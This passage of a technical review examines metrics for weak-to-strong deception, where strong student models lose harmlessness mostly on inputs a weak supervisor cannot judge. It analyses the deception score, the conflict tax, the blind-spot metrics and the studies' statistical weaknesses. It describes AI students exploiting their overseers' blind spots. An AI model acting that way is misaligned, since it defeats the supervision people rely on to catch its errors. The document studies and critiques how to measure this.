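4. On new questions, if P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions.

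The main experiments used ARC, a collection of science questions, as the labelled dataset, Qwen-14B as the student, and Qwen-1.8B as one of the supervisors. Compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, the method with this supervisor raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6% on science questions (SciQ), from 80.9% to 83.4% on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and from 81.4% to 83.9% on commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA). The ceiling model scored between 89.7% and 93.4%.

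Only part of this improvement came from knowing which questions the student could answer. Lang and colleagues also trained a version that included the classifier but did not use its scores to choose labels. This version reached 90.0% on SciQ, 82.6% on BoolQ and 82.3% on CosmosQA. On SciQ and BoolQ, most of the gain appeared without any selection, perhaps because the extra training on ARC helped by itself.

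The AUC tests the classifier more directly by measuring how well P(IK) separates questions the model answers correctly from those it answers wrongly. The table compares classifiers trained on the same kind of question with classifiers trained only on ARC.

| Test questions | AUC, trained on the same set | AUC, trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA | 0.88 | 0.80 |
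| Winogrande (harder commonsense questions) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Lang and colleagues describe the transfer from ARC as decent, which is fair for the first three sets. On mathematics, the classifier trained on ARC did slightly worse than chance. The two hardest sets also had the lowest AUCs when the classifier was trained on the same kind of question it was tested on. This is a problem for the split because the inputs a supervisor doesn't know are likely to be the harder ones.

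The marks used for training are also noisy, since they include lucky guesses. The classifier might also learn something other than what the model knows. Lang and colleagues list six examples that ask the model whether a proposed answer is right. In the three with P(IK) above 99%, the proposed answer is correct, such as "cancer" for the disease that occurs when cells divide without regulation. In the three with P(IK) near 13%, it is wrong but close, such as "acid snow" instead of acid rain. Six examples can't establish a pattern, but a classifier that gave low scores to wrong proposals would be of little use here, since a model can know that a proposal is wrong.

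Building the classifier from the strong model creates a further problem for studying deception, because researchers would be relying on that model to identify the questions on which its errors count against it. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may not be fully robust for this reason, citing results from Yang and colleagues.

### When nobody has correct labels

All of the methods above except measuring consistency need some correct labels. For tasks that people can't judge, researchers have proposed two substitutes. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on easy questions with known answers and applies it to hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct labels. It looks for answers that are consistent with each other, for example by searching the model's internal activations for a direction that separates a statement from its opposite.

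In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on data designed to be difficult for them. In one experiment, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so the methods seem most vulnerable to features that stand out strongly to the model.

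One of these features could be what a person believes. A method that found this feature would have the same fault as the human simulator. On inputs that people got wrong, researchers would conclude that the strong model didn't know the answers either, so the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell could look almost empty even if the model knew a great deal that people didn't.

These methods can also indicate that a student knows the answer when no correct answer exists. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value statements, which have no objectively correct answer. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, with AUCs above 0.8, but their confidence scores were about as high on the political statements as on the mathematics. Researchers who applied a fixed threshold to such scores would count many of the political statements as student-known.

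Easy-to-hard training did better in some cases. A classifier trained on simple comparisons of numbers also separated malicious computer commands from safe ones, with an AUC of 0.87 on the activations of Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on those of the 8B version. Canavan and colleagues could measure this difference because they had correct labels for the commands. On a task that nobody can label, researchers would not know which result they had.

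## Computing the deception score

A student trained on a second goal alongside its weak labels usually gets some test inputs wrong that it would have got right if trained on the labels alone. Yang and colleagues call this loss the conflict tax. Their deception score is the share of this tax that falls on inputs the student knows and the supervisor doesn't. The calculation needs four fine-tuned models. Two of them, the supervisor and the ceiling model, determine whether an input is known to the supervisor and to the student. The other two are students, one trained with the second goal and one without it, and they determine whether the input counts as a loss.

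Yang and colleagues released the method in June 2024. An extended version, which they published in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, added larger models, a test on honesty and a variant of the score for students with no second goal.

The conflict tax resembles reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Studies of reward hacking usually compare two qualities of a response, such as its style and how well it follows instructions. The deception score instead compares two groups of inputs on a single quality, which is harmlessness in nearly all the experiments.

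### Three sets of pairs and four models

The pairs come from CAI-Harmless, a dataset in which each prompt has a more harmless and a more harmful response. Yang and colleagues split the data at random into three sets of 4,000 pairs and followed these steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model and a large model on the first set with correct labels. The small model is the supervisor and the large one is the ceiling model.
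2. The supervisor labelled the second set.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on these weak labels alone. This copy is the reference student.
4. They fine-tuned another fresh copy on the same weak labels together with a goal that conflicts with harmlessness. This copy is the two-goal student.
5. All four models scored the third set, which none of them had trained on.

The reference student helps separate the effect of the second goal from the effect of bad labels. Both students learn from the same weak labels, so a mistake that comes from the labels should appear in both, and only the two-goal student's extra mistakes count toward the score. The separation is imperfect because a second run with the same goal would also change some answers.

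In the reward-model experiments, each model went through its data once in batches of 32, so the reference student had only 125 updates.

In all these experiments, an error means preferring the more harmful of two given responses. The researchers did not ask the students to write anything.

### Explicit conflict

Yang and colleagues created the conflict in two ways. The explicit version directly rewards the student for preferring harmful responses. Let w be the supervisor's confidence score on a training pair and s the student's. In the reward-model experiments, the reference student's loss on the pair is the cross-entropy

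CE(s, w) = −w log s − (1 − w) log(1 − s)

which is lowest when s equals w. The two-goal student has the same loss plus an extra term, which applies only while s is below 0.5:

loss = CE(s, w) + α × CE(s, 0)

The weight α is 0.5 in the main experiments. CE(s, 0) equals −log(1 − s), which shrinks as s approaches zero. The extra term therefore rewards the student for moving further towards the harmful response on pairs where it already prefers that response.

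Yang and colleagues describe this as a second supervisor that favors harmful responses and acts on the pairs where the student is unsure. It needs labels showing which response is harmful, because s is the student's score for the correct one. The two-goal student therefore gets some information from correct labels, with the sign reversed.

The effect of the extra term depends heavily on the weak label. Training adjusts the difference between the two rewards, and s is the logistic function of that difference. The slope of CE(s, w) with respect to the difference is s − w, and the slope of the extra term is 0.5s. Below 0.5, the total slope is 1.5s − w, which is zero when

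s = w ÷ 1.5

This balance point is below 0.5 only if w is below 0.75. If w is higher, the weak label outweighs the extra term and raises s past 0.5, where the extra term no longer applies. The table shows what happens to a student whose current score on a pair is 0.45.

| Supervisor's score (w) | Direction without the extra term | Direction with the extra term | Where the student's score would settle |
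|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | up | up | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | up | up | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | up | up slightly | 0.47 |
| 0.55 | up | down | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | down | down faster | 0.03 |

Yang and colleagues also use a supervisor score of 0.75 as the threshold for supervisor-known inputs. This is probably a coincidence, since a different α would move the balance point. But because the two values match, the explicit loss can hold the student below 0.5 only on pairs classed as supervisor-unknown. A student that only minimised this loss would tend to make its extra errors on those pairs.

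The calculation applies to training pairs, and 125 updates are too few for every pair to reach its balance point. Still, the training and test pairs come from the same random split, so the student is likely to treat similar test pairs similarly. A high deception score for a reward model under explicit conflict may therefore reflect the loss function more than the student.

With SimPO and DPO, the labels show only which response the supervisor prefers, so there is no w to fit. The extra term is the ordinary loss with the correct order reversed. It again has a weight of 0.5 and applies only while the student prefers the wrong response. In SimPO's case, if the weak label is right, the extra term cancels at most half of the push towards the correct response, so it can slow learning but not reverse it. If the label is wrong, the extra term makes the push towards the wrong response 50% stronger.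 The wrong labels it reinforces are all on supervisor-unknown pairs, because a supervisor that prefers the wrong response has a score below 0.5.

### Implicit conflict

The implicit version adds 4,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. These pairs have correct labels. For a reward model, the loss is

loss = average of CE(s, w) over the harmlessness pairs + average of CE(s, 1) over the helpfulness pairs

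In the second average, s is the student's score for the more helpful response. The conflict arises because a student that learns to prefer responses that give people what they ask for may also prefer them when the request is dangerous, even though this loss doesn't reward harm directly.

Yang and colleagues consider this the more realistic setting because developers usually want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. Its results are also easier to interpret because the loss has no built-in cutoff at 0.75. However, the helpfulness labels don't come from the weak supervisor. Yang and colleagues left for future work the case where one supervisor labels both goals, although a person training an assistant would often do this.

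The two-goal student also trains on more data than the reference student, 8,000 pairs rather than 4,000. Some of the lost accuracy could come from the additional training, or from having to fit any second kind of data. A third student, trained on the weak labels and 4,000 pairs unrelated to harm, would help tell these causes apart, but the experiments did not include one.

The score also doesn't measure the student's gains on other goals. Yang and colleagues describe the student as giving up harmlessness for better performance on another goal, but they calculate the score only from harmlessness pairs, so it would be the same if the student had become no more helpful.

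### The formula and an example

A test input is a flip if the reference student's score is at least 0.5 and the two-goal student's score is below 0.5. The input belongs to the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell if the ceiling model's score is at least 0.75 and the supervisor's is below 0.75. The formula is

deception score = flips in the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell ÷ all flips

The pair about stealing electricity is a flip in this cell, so it adds one to both the numerator and denominator. If the reference student had scored 0.49 on it instead of 0.53, the pair would have added nothing to either.

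The next table has invented counts for a full test set of 4,000 inputs.

| Cell | Inputs | Reference student right | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know | 900 | 880 | 20 |
| Only the student knows | 1,000 | 800 | 120 |
| Only the supervisor knows | 300 | 220 | 30 |
| Neither knows | 1,800 | 900 | 230 |
| Total | 4,000 | 2,800 | 400 |

The deception score is 120 ÷ 400, or 0.30.

The score excludes the 1,200 inputs that the reference student gets wrong, whatever the two-goal student does with them. Of these, 200 are in the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell. If the two-goal student also gets those 200 wrong, it makes 320 errors in that cell, but the score counts only 120. Excluding these inputs is reasonable for measuring the effect of the second goal, but anyone who had to rely on the student would care about all 320 errors.

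The conflict tax also doesn't count improvements, so it can differ from the drop in accuracy. Suppose the two-goal student gets 150 of those 1,200 inputs right. Accuracy then falls by 6.25 percentage points, from 70% to 63.75%, even though answers to 10% of the test set changed from right to wrong.

The reference student's quality affects which inputs the score can include. If the reference student copied every weak label, it would be wrong wherever the supervisor was wrong, so none of those inputs could become flips. This would exclude the inputs on which the supervisor is confidently wrong, where errors are hardest to catch. The only possible flips on supervisor-unknown inputs would be those where the supervisor was right with a score between 0.5 and 0.75.

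The score is the share of flips that fall in the cell, so it doesn't measure the size of the conflict tax. A student with only 10 flips, 3 of them in the cell, would also score 0.30, even though its second goal had done much less damage. The number of flips should therefore appear next to the score. A score of 0.30 should also be compared with 0.25, because the cell contains a quarter of the inputs.

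### The expected order of losses

Yang and colleagues expect the conflict tax to fall first on inputs neither model knows, then on those only the supervisor knows, then on those both know, and last on those only the student knows. In the example, the cell where neither model knows the answer has the most flips, as expected, but the student-only cell comes second instead of last.

The deception score tests only part of this order. If 20 of the flips moved from inputs that neither model knows to inputs that both know, the student would depart further from the expected order, but its score would still be 0.30.

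On a strict reading, the student should lose no correct answers on inputs that only it knows until it has none left in the other cells. The reference student has 900 correct answers on inputs that neither model knows, more than enough for all 400 flips, so the expected score would be zero. Yang and colleagues come close to this reading when they treat any positive score as evidence of the phenomenon. But one chance flip on an input that only the student knows is enough to make the score positive, so the size of the score and how it varies between models are more informative than whether it is above zero.

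### Results for reward models

The reward-model experiments used four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and two OPT models (2022) with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. In most combinations, the reference student was more accurate than its supervisor, and in some, the two-goal student was also more accurate. All the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and those above 0.5 occurred mostly when the supervisor was GPT-2-Base, the smallest model.

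Yang and colleagues suggest that the students could identify from the supervisor's scores which pairs it was unsure about, and gave up accuracy on those pairs to meet the second goal. The balance point at 0.75 is a simpler explanation for explicit conflict, but it can't explain the results for implicit conflict, which lacks the extra term that explicit conflict has.

The scores may also be less precise than they look. With GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, the students' accuracies were all roughly 96% or higher. A student with 96% accuracy makes 160 errors on 4,000 pairs, only some of which are flips. If 100 were flips and 30 of those fell in the cell, the score would be 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.40. Small differences in score between these students are therefore unreliable.

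### Results for SimPO and DPO

If students needed the supervisor's scores to find its weak spots, the effect should disappear when they don't have access to those scores. Yang and colleagues tested this with SimPO and DPO, and added Mistral-7B, a more capable model from 2023. Each student first trained to produce the responses its supervisor had chosen, then on the preference pairs.

The scores were still positive. With the other model held fixed, they rose with a more capable student and fell with a more capable supervisor. With GPT-2-XL as the supervisor under SimPO, OPT-2.7B, OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B scored 0.10, 0.28 and 0.58 under explicit conflict, and 0.19, 0.27 and 0.40 under implicit conflict. However, the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell also grew.

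Yang and colleagues infer that strong models may be able to work out roughly what their supervisor knows from which of its labels are right and wrong. But the scores could also arise because wrong labels make a student less certain on similar inputs, so a second goal can change its answers more easily there, even if the student doesn't represent what the supervisor knows. Among the remedies they tried, supervising through an intermediate model lowered the scores somewhat, while training only on correct labels with a supervisor score of at least 0.75 did little, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation either.

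A bigger problem with these experiments is that many SimPO students were not very accurate. With GPT-2-Base or GPT-2-Medium as the supervisor, the students did worse than the supervisor, even without a second goal. Better supervisors helped, but their students still didn't consistently outperform them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is a lot of room for improvement.

This weakens the case for treating the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell as special. Yang and colleagues regard correct answers there as the main benefit of weak-to-strong training. When the reference student is less accurate than its supervisor, much of that benefit has not appeared, and many inputs drop out before the second goal can affect them. The score falls as the supervisor improves, so the weakest supervisors produce the highest scores. Their SimPO students also learned least successfully.

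The DPO scores were also positive, but they are based on a different confidence score, so comparing their sizes directly with the SimPO results would be unwise.

### Llama models and other goals

The extended version of the paper tested three students trained with SimPO: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 70 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Training every weight of the 70-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so Yang and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. They used LoRA for the smaller models too, to keep the comparison fair.

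The larger Llama 3 model followed the earlier pattern. Yang and colleagues also compared the two 8-billion-parameter models, which are the same size but differ in capability, and concluded that capability matters more than size. That is plausible, but the comparison uses only one run of each model with each supervisor, and two runs of the same model might also have differed.

Another small test made honesty the main goal. The prompts were questions nobody can answer, and the correct response was to admit this. Helpfulness was again the second goal, since a student that learns to provide information may prefer an invented answer. The three sets had 400 pairs each. The students were GPT-2 models trained with SimPO, and the two-goal students also received 2,000 helpfulness pairs. The deception scores were again positive.

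The honesty test adds little support for the other results. Its students scored roughly 80% or more on 400 test pairs, so each made at most about 80 errors and had even fewer flips. GPT-4 wrote all of the preferred responses and Llama 2 wrote all of the others, so a model could learn to recognise GPT-4's style without learning anything about honesty. The ceiling model could then pass the knowledge test on a pair by recognising that style.

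In each of these experiments, the test pairs came from the same dataset as the weakly labeled pairs, but a student's advantage over its supervisor can shrink on new data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a Qwen3-8B student trained on weak labels for Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on test pairs from the same dataset, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. The inputs each model knows would probably change too, so a deception score measured on CAI-Harmless may not hold for other kinds of harmful request.

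Yang and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to train assistants. Osooli and colleagues later did, but they measured blind-spot deception, which has no reference student and counts all of a student's errors in its denominator. Their results can't show whether the deception score would behave the same way under reinforcement learning.

### The absolute deception score

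To measure errors in the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell when there is no second goal, Yang and colleagues replaced the reference student with the ceiling model. The student under test is now the one trained on weak labels alone, and an input counts if the ceiling model gets it right and this student gets it wrong:

absolute deception score = counted inputs in the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell ÷ all counted inputs

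In the example of 4,000 inputs, the student trained on weak labels alone gets 200 inputs wrong in this cell. The ordinary score ignores these errors, but the absolute score uses them as its numerator. The student also gets 20 wrong among the inputs that both models know. The ceiling model is right on all 220, since a score of at least 0.75 always means a correct answer. The student's other 980 errors are on student-unknown inputs. If the ceiling model is right on 280 of these, with scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the absolute deception score is 200 ÷ (200 + 20 + 280), or 0.40, even though the student had only one goal.

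In the experiments, most absolute scores were well above zero, and they rose as the gap between the supervisor and the strong model grew. Yang and colleagues call this spontaneous deception, but they note that as the strong model improves, more of the supervisor's wrong labels fall on inputs that the strong model knows. Wrong labels alone could therefore raise the score, and they say they can't fully separate this effect from a change in the strong model's own tendencies.

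A stronger ceiling model can raise the absolute deception score even when the student's answers stay the same. Suppose the supervisor gets 1,000 test inputs wrong, all of them supervisor-unknown, and the student copies every weak label, so it makes the same 1,000 errors. If the ceiling model gets 500 of these inputs right, 300 of them with a score of at least 0.75, the absolute deception score is 300 ÷ 500, or 0.60. If a stronger ceiling model gets 800 right, 700 of them with a score of at least 0.75, the absolute deception score rises to about 0.88.

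This is why Yang and colleagues rely mainly on the ordinary score, where both students have the same weak labels. They also calculated absolute scores for students with the implicit second goal, again using the ceiling model as the reference. These scores were higher than those of students trained on weak labels alone. Wrong labels can't explain the difference by themselves, because both groups had the same ones, but the 4,000 additional training pairs might explain part of it.

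## Scoring confident errors without a ceiling model

The absolute deception score depends on the ceiling model, so it can change even when the student's answers don't. In April 2026, Osooli and colleagues proposed two metrics that need no ceiling model. Both use only the student's and supervisor's confidence scores on pairs with correct labels, so researchers can calculate them for any two models whose token probabilities are available.

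### Blind-spot and broad deception

Blind-spot deception counts errors where the student strongly prefers the wrong response and the supervisor is close to undecided. For a chosen distance τ,

blind-spot deception = errors with a student score below 0.5 − τ and a supervisor score within τ of 0.5 ÷ all of the student's errors

The main results use τ = 0.25, so an error counts if the student's score is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75.

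Broad deception has the same denominator and the same condition on the student, but it allows any supervisor score below 0.5 + τ, so it also counts errors where the supervisor is confidently wrong. The table applies both metrics to four invented pairs, all of which the student gets wrong.

| Pair | Student's score | Supervisor's score | Blind-spot deception | Broad deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
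| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | counts | counts |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | doesn't count | counts |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | doesn't count | doesn't count |

If these were the student's only errors, its blind-spot deception would be 0.25 and its broad deception 0.50.

Osooli and colleagues treat blind-spot deception as the main metric because a student may have inherited an error like the one on pair 2 from its supervisor. That is a good reason if the aim is to find errors the supervisor didn't cause, but less so for finding errors it can't catch, since comparing the two models' answers would expose the error on pair 1 but not the one on pair 2.

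The newer metrics also require more confidence from the student than the deception score does. Yang and colleagues count the two-goal student's error on the pair about stealing electricity, but the student's score of 0.30 on that pair is too high for the error to count under either newer metric at τ = 0.25.

### What the metric leaves out

The deception score needs four fine-tuned models, while blind-spot deception needs only two. Because it leaves out the reference student, it can't separate the errors a training goal caused from those the student would have made anyway. It also leaves out the ceiling model, so it doesn't test whether the student could have answered correctly. If anything, a student's confidence in a wrong answer suggests that it doesn't know the right one.

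The deception score divides by flips, but blind-spot deception divides by every error, including errors on inputs that were too hard for both models. Suppose a student makes 1,000 errors, 100 of them confident and in the supervisor's blind spot, so its blind-spot deception is 0.10. If it made another 1,000 hesitant errors, the score would fall to 0.05, even though the student would be worse and its confident errors would be the same.

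### Four training pipelines

Osooli and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the supervisor and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. They took 15,000 pairs each from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they treated the safer response as the correct one. They split each dataset into three sets of 5,000 for training the supervisor, relabelling and testing, as Yang and colleagues did.

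The four pipelines differ in how the supervisor and the student trained. The supervisor trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the student with SFT or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In SFT, a model trains only on the preferred response of each pair, which it learns to reproduce. RLHF is the standard pipeline, with a reward model fitted to human labels. RLAIF works the same way, except that the labels come from an AI model, in this case the supervisor. Below, "RLHF → SFT" means an RLHF supervisor and an SFT student.

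The researchers obtained weak labels by using a fixed prompt template to ask the supervisor to choose between the two responses. A supervisor could therefore label one response as better while its confidence score favoured the other.

None of the students had a conflicting second goal. The researchers ran each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the results, which improves on the single runs used for the deception scores. The table gives their results at τ = 0.25. "Student variance" is the variance of the student's confidence scores.

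| Dataset | Pipeline | Errors on 5,000 test pairs | Student variance | Blind-spot deception | Broad deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 2,494 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 2,513 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → SFT | 2,498 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 2,339 | 0.088 | 0.457 | 0.486 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 2,491 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.138 |
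| HH-RLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 2,802 | 0.041 | 0.162 | 0.238 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → SFT | 2,500 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.132 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 2,722 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.300 |

Blind-spot deception ranges from 0.002 to 0.457, and within each dataset both RLAIF students score higher than both SFT students. Of the two RLAIF students, the one with the RLHF supervisor scores far higher on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the one with the SFT supervisor does on HH-RLHF. Osooli and colleagues conclude that the supervisor's training affects where its blind spots are.

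Their main finding is that blind-spot deception rises with student variance. The rank correlation between the two is 0.929, where 1 would mean that both put the settings in the same order. The covariance between the student's and the supervisor's scores has a lower rank correlation with blind-spot deception, 0.595. They therefore suggest that student variance could serve as an early warning.

The correlation is still 0.893 without the one extreme setting, RLHF → RLAIF on PKU-SafeRLHF. But part of it comes from differences between the datasets. The correlation is 0.8 within PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.6 within HH-RLHF, with only four settings in each. Each supervisor also labelled data for two students, so the eight settings aren't independent and the published p-value of 0.001 is probably too small. Osooli and colleagues call the evidence exploratory.

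### The risk bound

The researchers chose these quantities because they appear in a bound on the student's error. Call the average squared difference between a model's reward and the true reward its risk, and the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's rewards their misfit. Then

√(student's risk) ≤ √(supervisor's risk) + √misfit

The student's distance from the truth is at most the supervisor's distance from the truth plus the student's distance from the supervisor. If the supervisor's risk is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.01, the student's risk is at most (0.2 + 0.1)², or 0.09. Osooli and colleagues expand the risk and the misfit into biases, variances and covariances, including the student's variance.

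The bound is never lower than the supervisor's own risk, so it can't show that a student has improved on its supervisor. A result from Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, gives misfit the opposite sign:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

With the same numbers, the student's error is at most 0.03 plus ε. ε is zero when the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. Disagreement with the supervisor is then a good sign, because the student has averaged out mistakes peculiar to one supervisor. Both inequalities can be true at once. Misfit alone doesn't show whether a student has corrected its supervisor's mistakes or added new ones.

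Osooli and colleagues' estimate of the bound has a more basic difficulty. Because not every pipeline has a reward model, they used confidence scores in place of rewards. The true reward was the supervisor's score for the response that humans preferred, and the supervisor's reward was its score for the response it had labelled as better. If the weak label is right, these are the same number and the pair adds nothing to the supervisor's risk. If the label is wrong, the two scores add up to 1, and the pair adds the square of their difference. That is 0.01 for scores of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.81 for scores of 0.95 and 0.05.

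This means that a supervisor with a score of 0.5 on every pair would have no risk, even if every label it gave was wrong. The paper's figures for "weak-to-strong risk" are also values of the bound rather than measured errors, which one can confirm by putting the other published terms into the formula. Their rank correlation with blind-spot deception is 0.833, but that is hard to interpret because one of the terms in the bound is student variance itself.

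The same terms indicate how good the weak labels were. If most labels were right, the stand-in for the true reward would usually equal the supervisor's reward, and their covariance would be close to their variance. For the SFT supervisor, the variance is 0.0153 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.027 on HH-RLHF, while the covariances are 0.00007 and −0.0007. We would expect covariances this close to zero if about half of the labels were wrong.

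### Students at chance accuracy

The error counts make these scores very hard to interpret. The students made between 2,339 and 2,802 errors on 5,000 pairs, so their accuracies ranged from 53% down to 44%. Tossing a coin for every pair would give between about 2,430 and 2,570 errors 95% of the time, and five of the eight students fall in that range. Only RLHF → RLAIF on PKU-SafeRLHF did better, and both RLAIF students on HH-RLHF did worse.

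With accuracies like these, the metric can't show that a student could have avoided its errors. Even RLHF → RLAIF on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has the highest blind-spot deception, was right on only 53% of the pairs. The results show little sign of what the metric is meant to detect, which is a capable model failing in its supervisor's blind spots.

The accuracies reflect the confidence score more than the students. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 open models on pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, ranking the responses by their average log-probability per token. Accuracy on the test pairs ranged from 49.5% to 52.9%, and models already trained on preferences did no better than the others. On a synthetic dataset, 13 of the 14 models scored between 81% and 95%, so the score can work when the responses differ in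 a way that affects their probabilities.

The training methods also give little reason to expect a better ranking. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on preferred responses, as in SFT, and found no significant increase in ranking accuracy. They consider this unsurprising because the training doesn't show which of two responses is better. DPO does train on that comparison, but in their experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the point of lowest validation loss. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the responses it generates and doesn't directly train it to rank two texts that someone else wrote.

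A student could therefore generate mostly harmless responses and still rank these pairs at chance. The reward models in the RLAIF pipelines might have ranked them well, because they were trained to rank, but Osooli and colleagues scored the language models instead. Yang and colleagues avoid part of this problem because SimPO trains the same per-token quantity that their confidence score uses.

Weak labels that were wrong half the time would also produce students at chance. So would a fault in how the evaluation matched labels to responses, and the published figures can't rule that out. A ceiling model, such as a Llama 8B model trained on 5,000 human labels, would have helped narrow down the cause. If it also scored near 50%, the confidence score or the evaluation would be the likely cause. If it scored 80%, the weak labels or the student's training would be more likely.

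The student's confidence scores are also poorly calibrated. If they were well calibrated, choices scored at 0.75 or higher would be wrong no more than a quarter of the time. On PKU-SafeRLHF, RLHF → RLAIF made at least 1,137 errors in which it scored the correct response below 0.25, and it got only 2,661 pairs right. Even if it had been confident on all the pairs it got right, 30% of its confident choices would have been wrong. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds in which a student's calibration depends on its supervisor's, and warns that too much training on weak labels leads to overfitting. Poor calibration is therefore an expected result of training on weak labels.

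### How much of the correlation follows from the definitions

A student can't make confident errors unless its scores spread out. If every score lies between 0.25 and 0.75, blind-spot deception at τ = 0.25 is zero, however many errors the student makes. When scores average 0.5, a variance of 0.014 allows at most 18% of them to fall below 0.25, while a variance of 0.088 allows up to 58%. Some correlation between variance and blind-spot deception therefore follows from how the metric is defined.

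A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose both models' scores average 0.5 and follow bell-shaped distributions, with the variances and covariances that Osooli and colleagues published. We can then predict both metrics without knowing which response in a pair is correct. The correlation in the third column is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so unlike the covariance, it doesn't grow when the scores spread out.

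| Dataset | Pipeline | Correlation between student's and supervisor's scores | Broad, predicted | Broad, reported | Blind-spot, predicted | Blind-spot, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.93 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 0.87 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → SFT | 0.75 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
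| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.48 | 0.399 | 0.486 | 0.367 | 0.457 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.95 | 0.115 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 0.52 | 0.214 | 0.238 | 0.163 | 0.162 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → SFT | 0.56 | 0.114 | 0.132 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.89 | 0.264 | 0.300 | 0.079 | 0.073 |

The predictions are rough. Scores can't go below 0 or above 1, so the bell shape fits worst where the variance is largest. The variances also come from the relabelled set, while the two metrics come from the test set. The predicted values still put all eight settings in the reported order on both metrics, although two of the blind-spot predictions are nearly tied.

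For broad deception, the spread of the student's scores accounts for almost all of the differences in the reported values across settings. The reported values and student variance rank the settings in the same order, with a rank correlation of 1. Almost any student at chance accuracy would show the same relationship, because about half of its confident choices are wrong regardless of what it has learned.

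Blind-spot deception also depends on how closely the student's scores follow the supervisor's. If the scores were identical, it would be zero, since no score can be both below 0.25 and between 0.25 and 0.75. This explains the reversal on HH-RLHF. The RLHF → RLAIF student's scores are more spread out, but their correlation with its supervisor's scores is 0.89, so when the student is confidently wrong, the supervisor usually is too. These shared errors make up 0.227 of the student's broad deception of 0.300. For SFT → RLAIF, where the correlation is 0.52, they make up only 0.076 of 0.238.

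Osooli and colleagues are therefore right that student variance isn't the whole explanation. But one student's scores stayed closer to its supervisor's than the other's did, and that is enough to explain the rest without supposing that the two supervisors have different blind spots.

### Two sets of standard deviations

The calculation relies on the variances in the main results, and a supplementary table contradicts one of them. The table lists a standard deviation of 0.117 for RLHF → RLAIF on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the main results give a variance of 0.088, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.297.

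The error counts support the larger standard deviation. At τ = 0.30, this student's broad deception includes 898 errors, all with student scores below 0.2. If its scores average 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.117 allows at most about 660 of the 5,000 scores to be that low. The average could be lower than 0.5, but whatever it is, the counts at all the published thresholds together require a standard deviation of at least 0.139.

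Mislabelled rows in the supplementary table probably explain the mismatch between the two tables. The students' standard deviations there, in reverse order, match the square roots of the main table's variances. The correlation of 0.929 uses the main table, so this mistake doesn't affect it.

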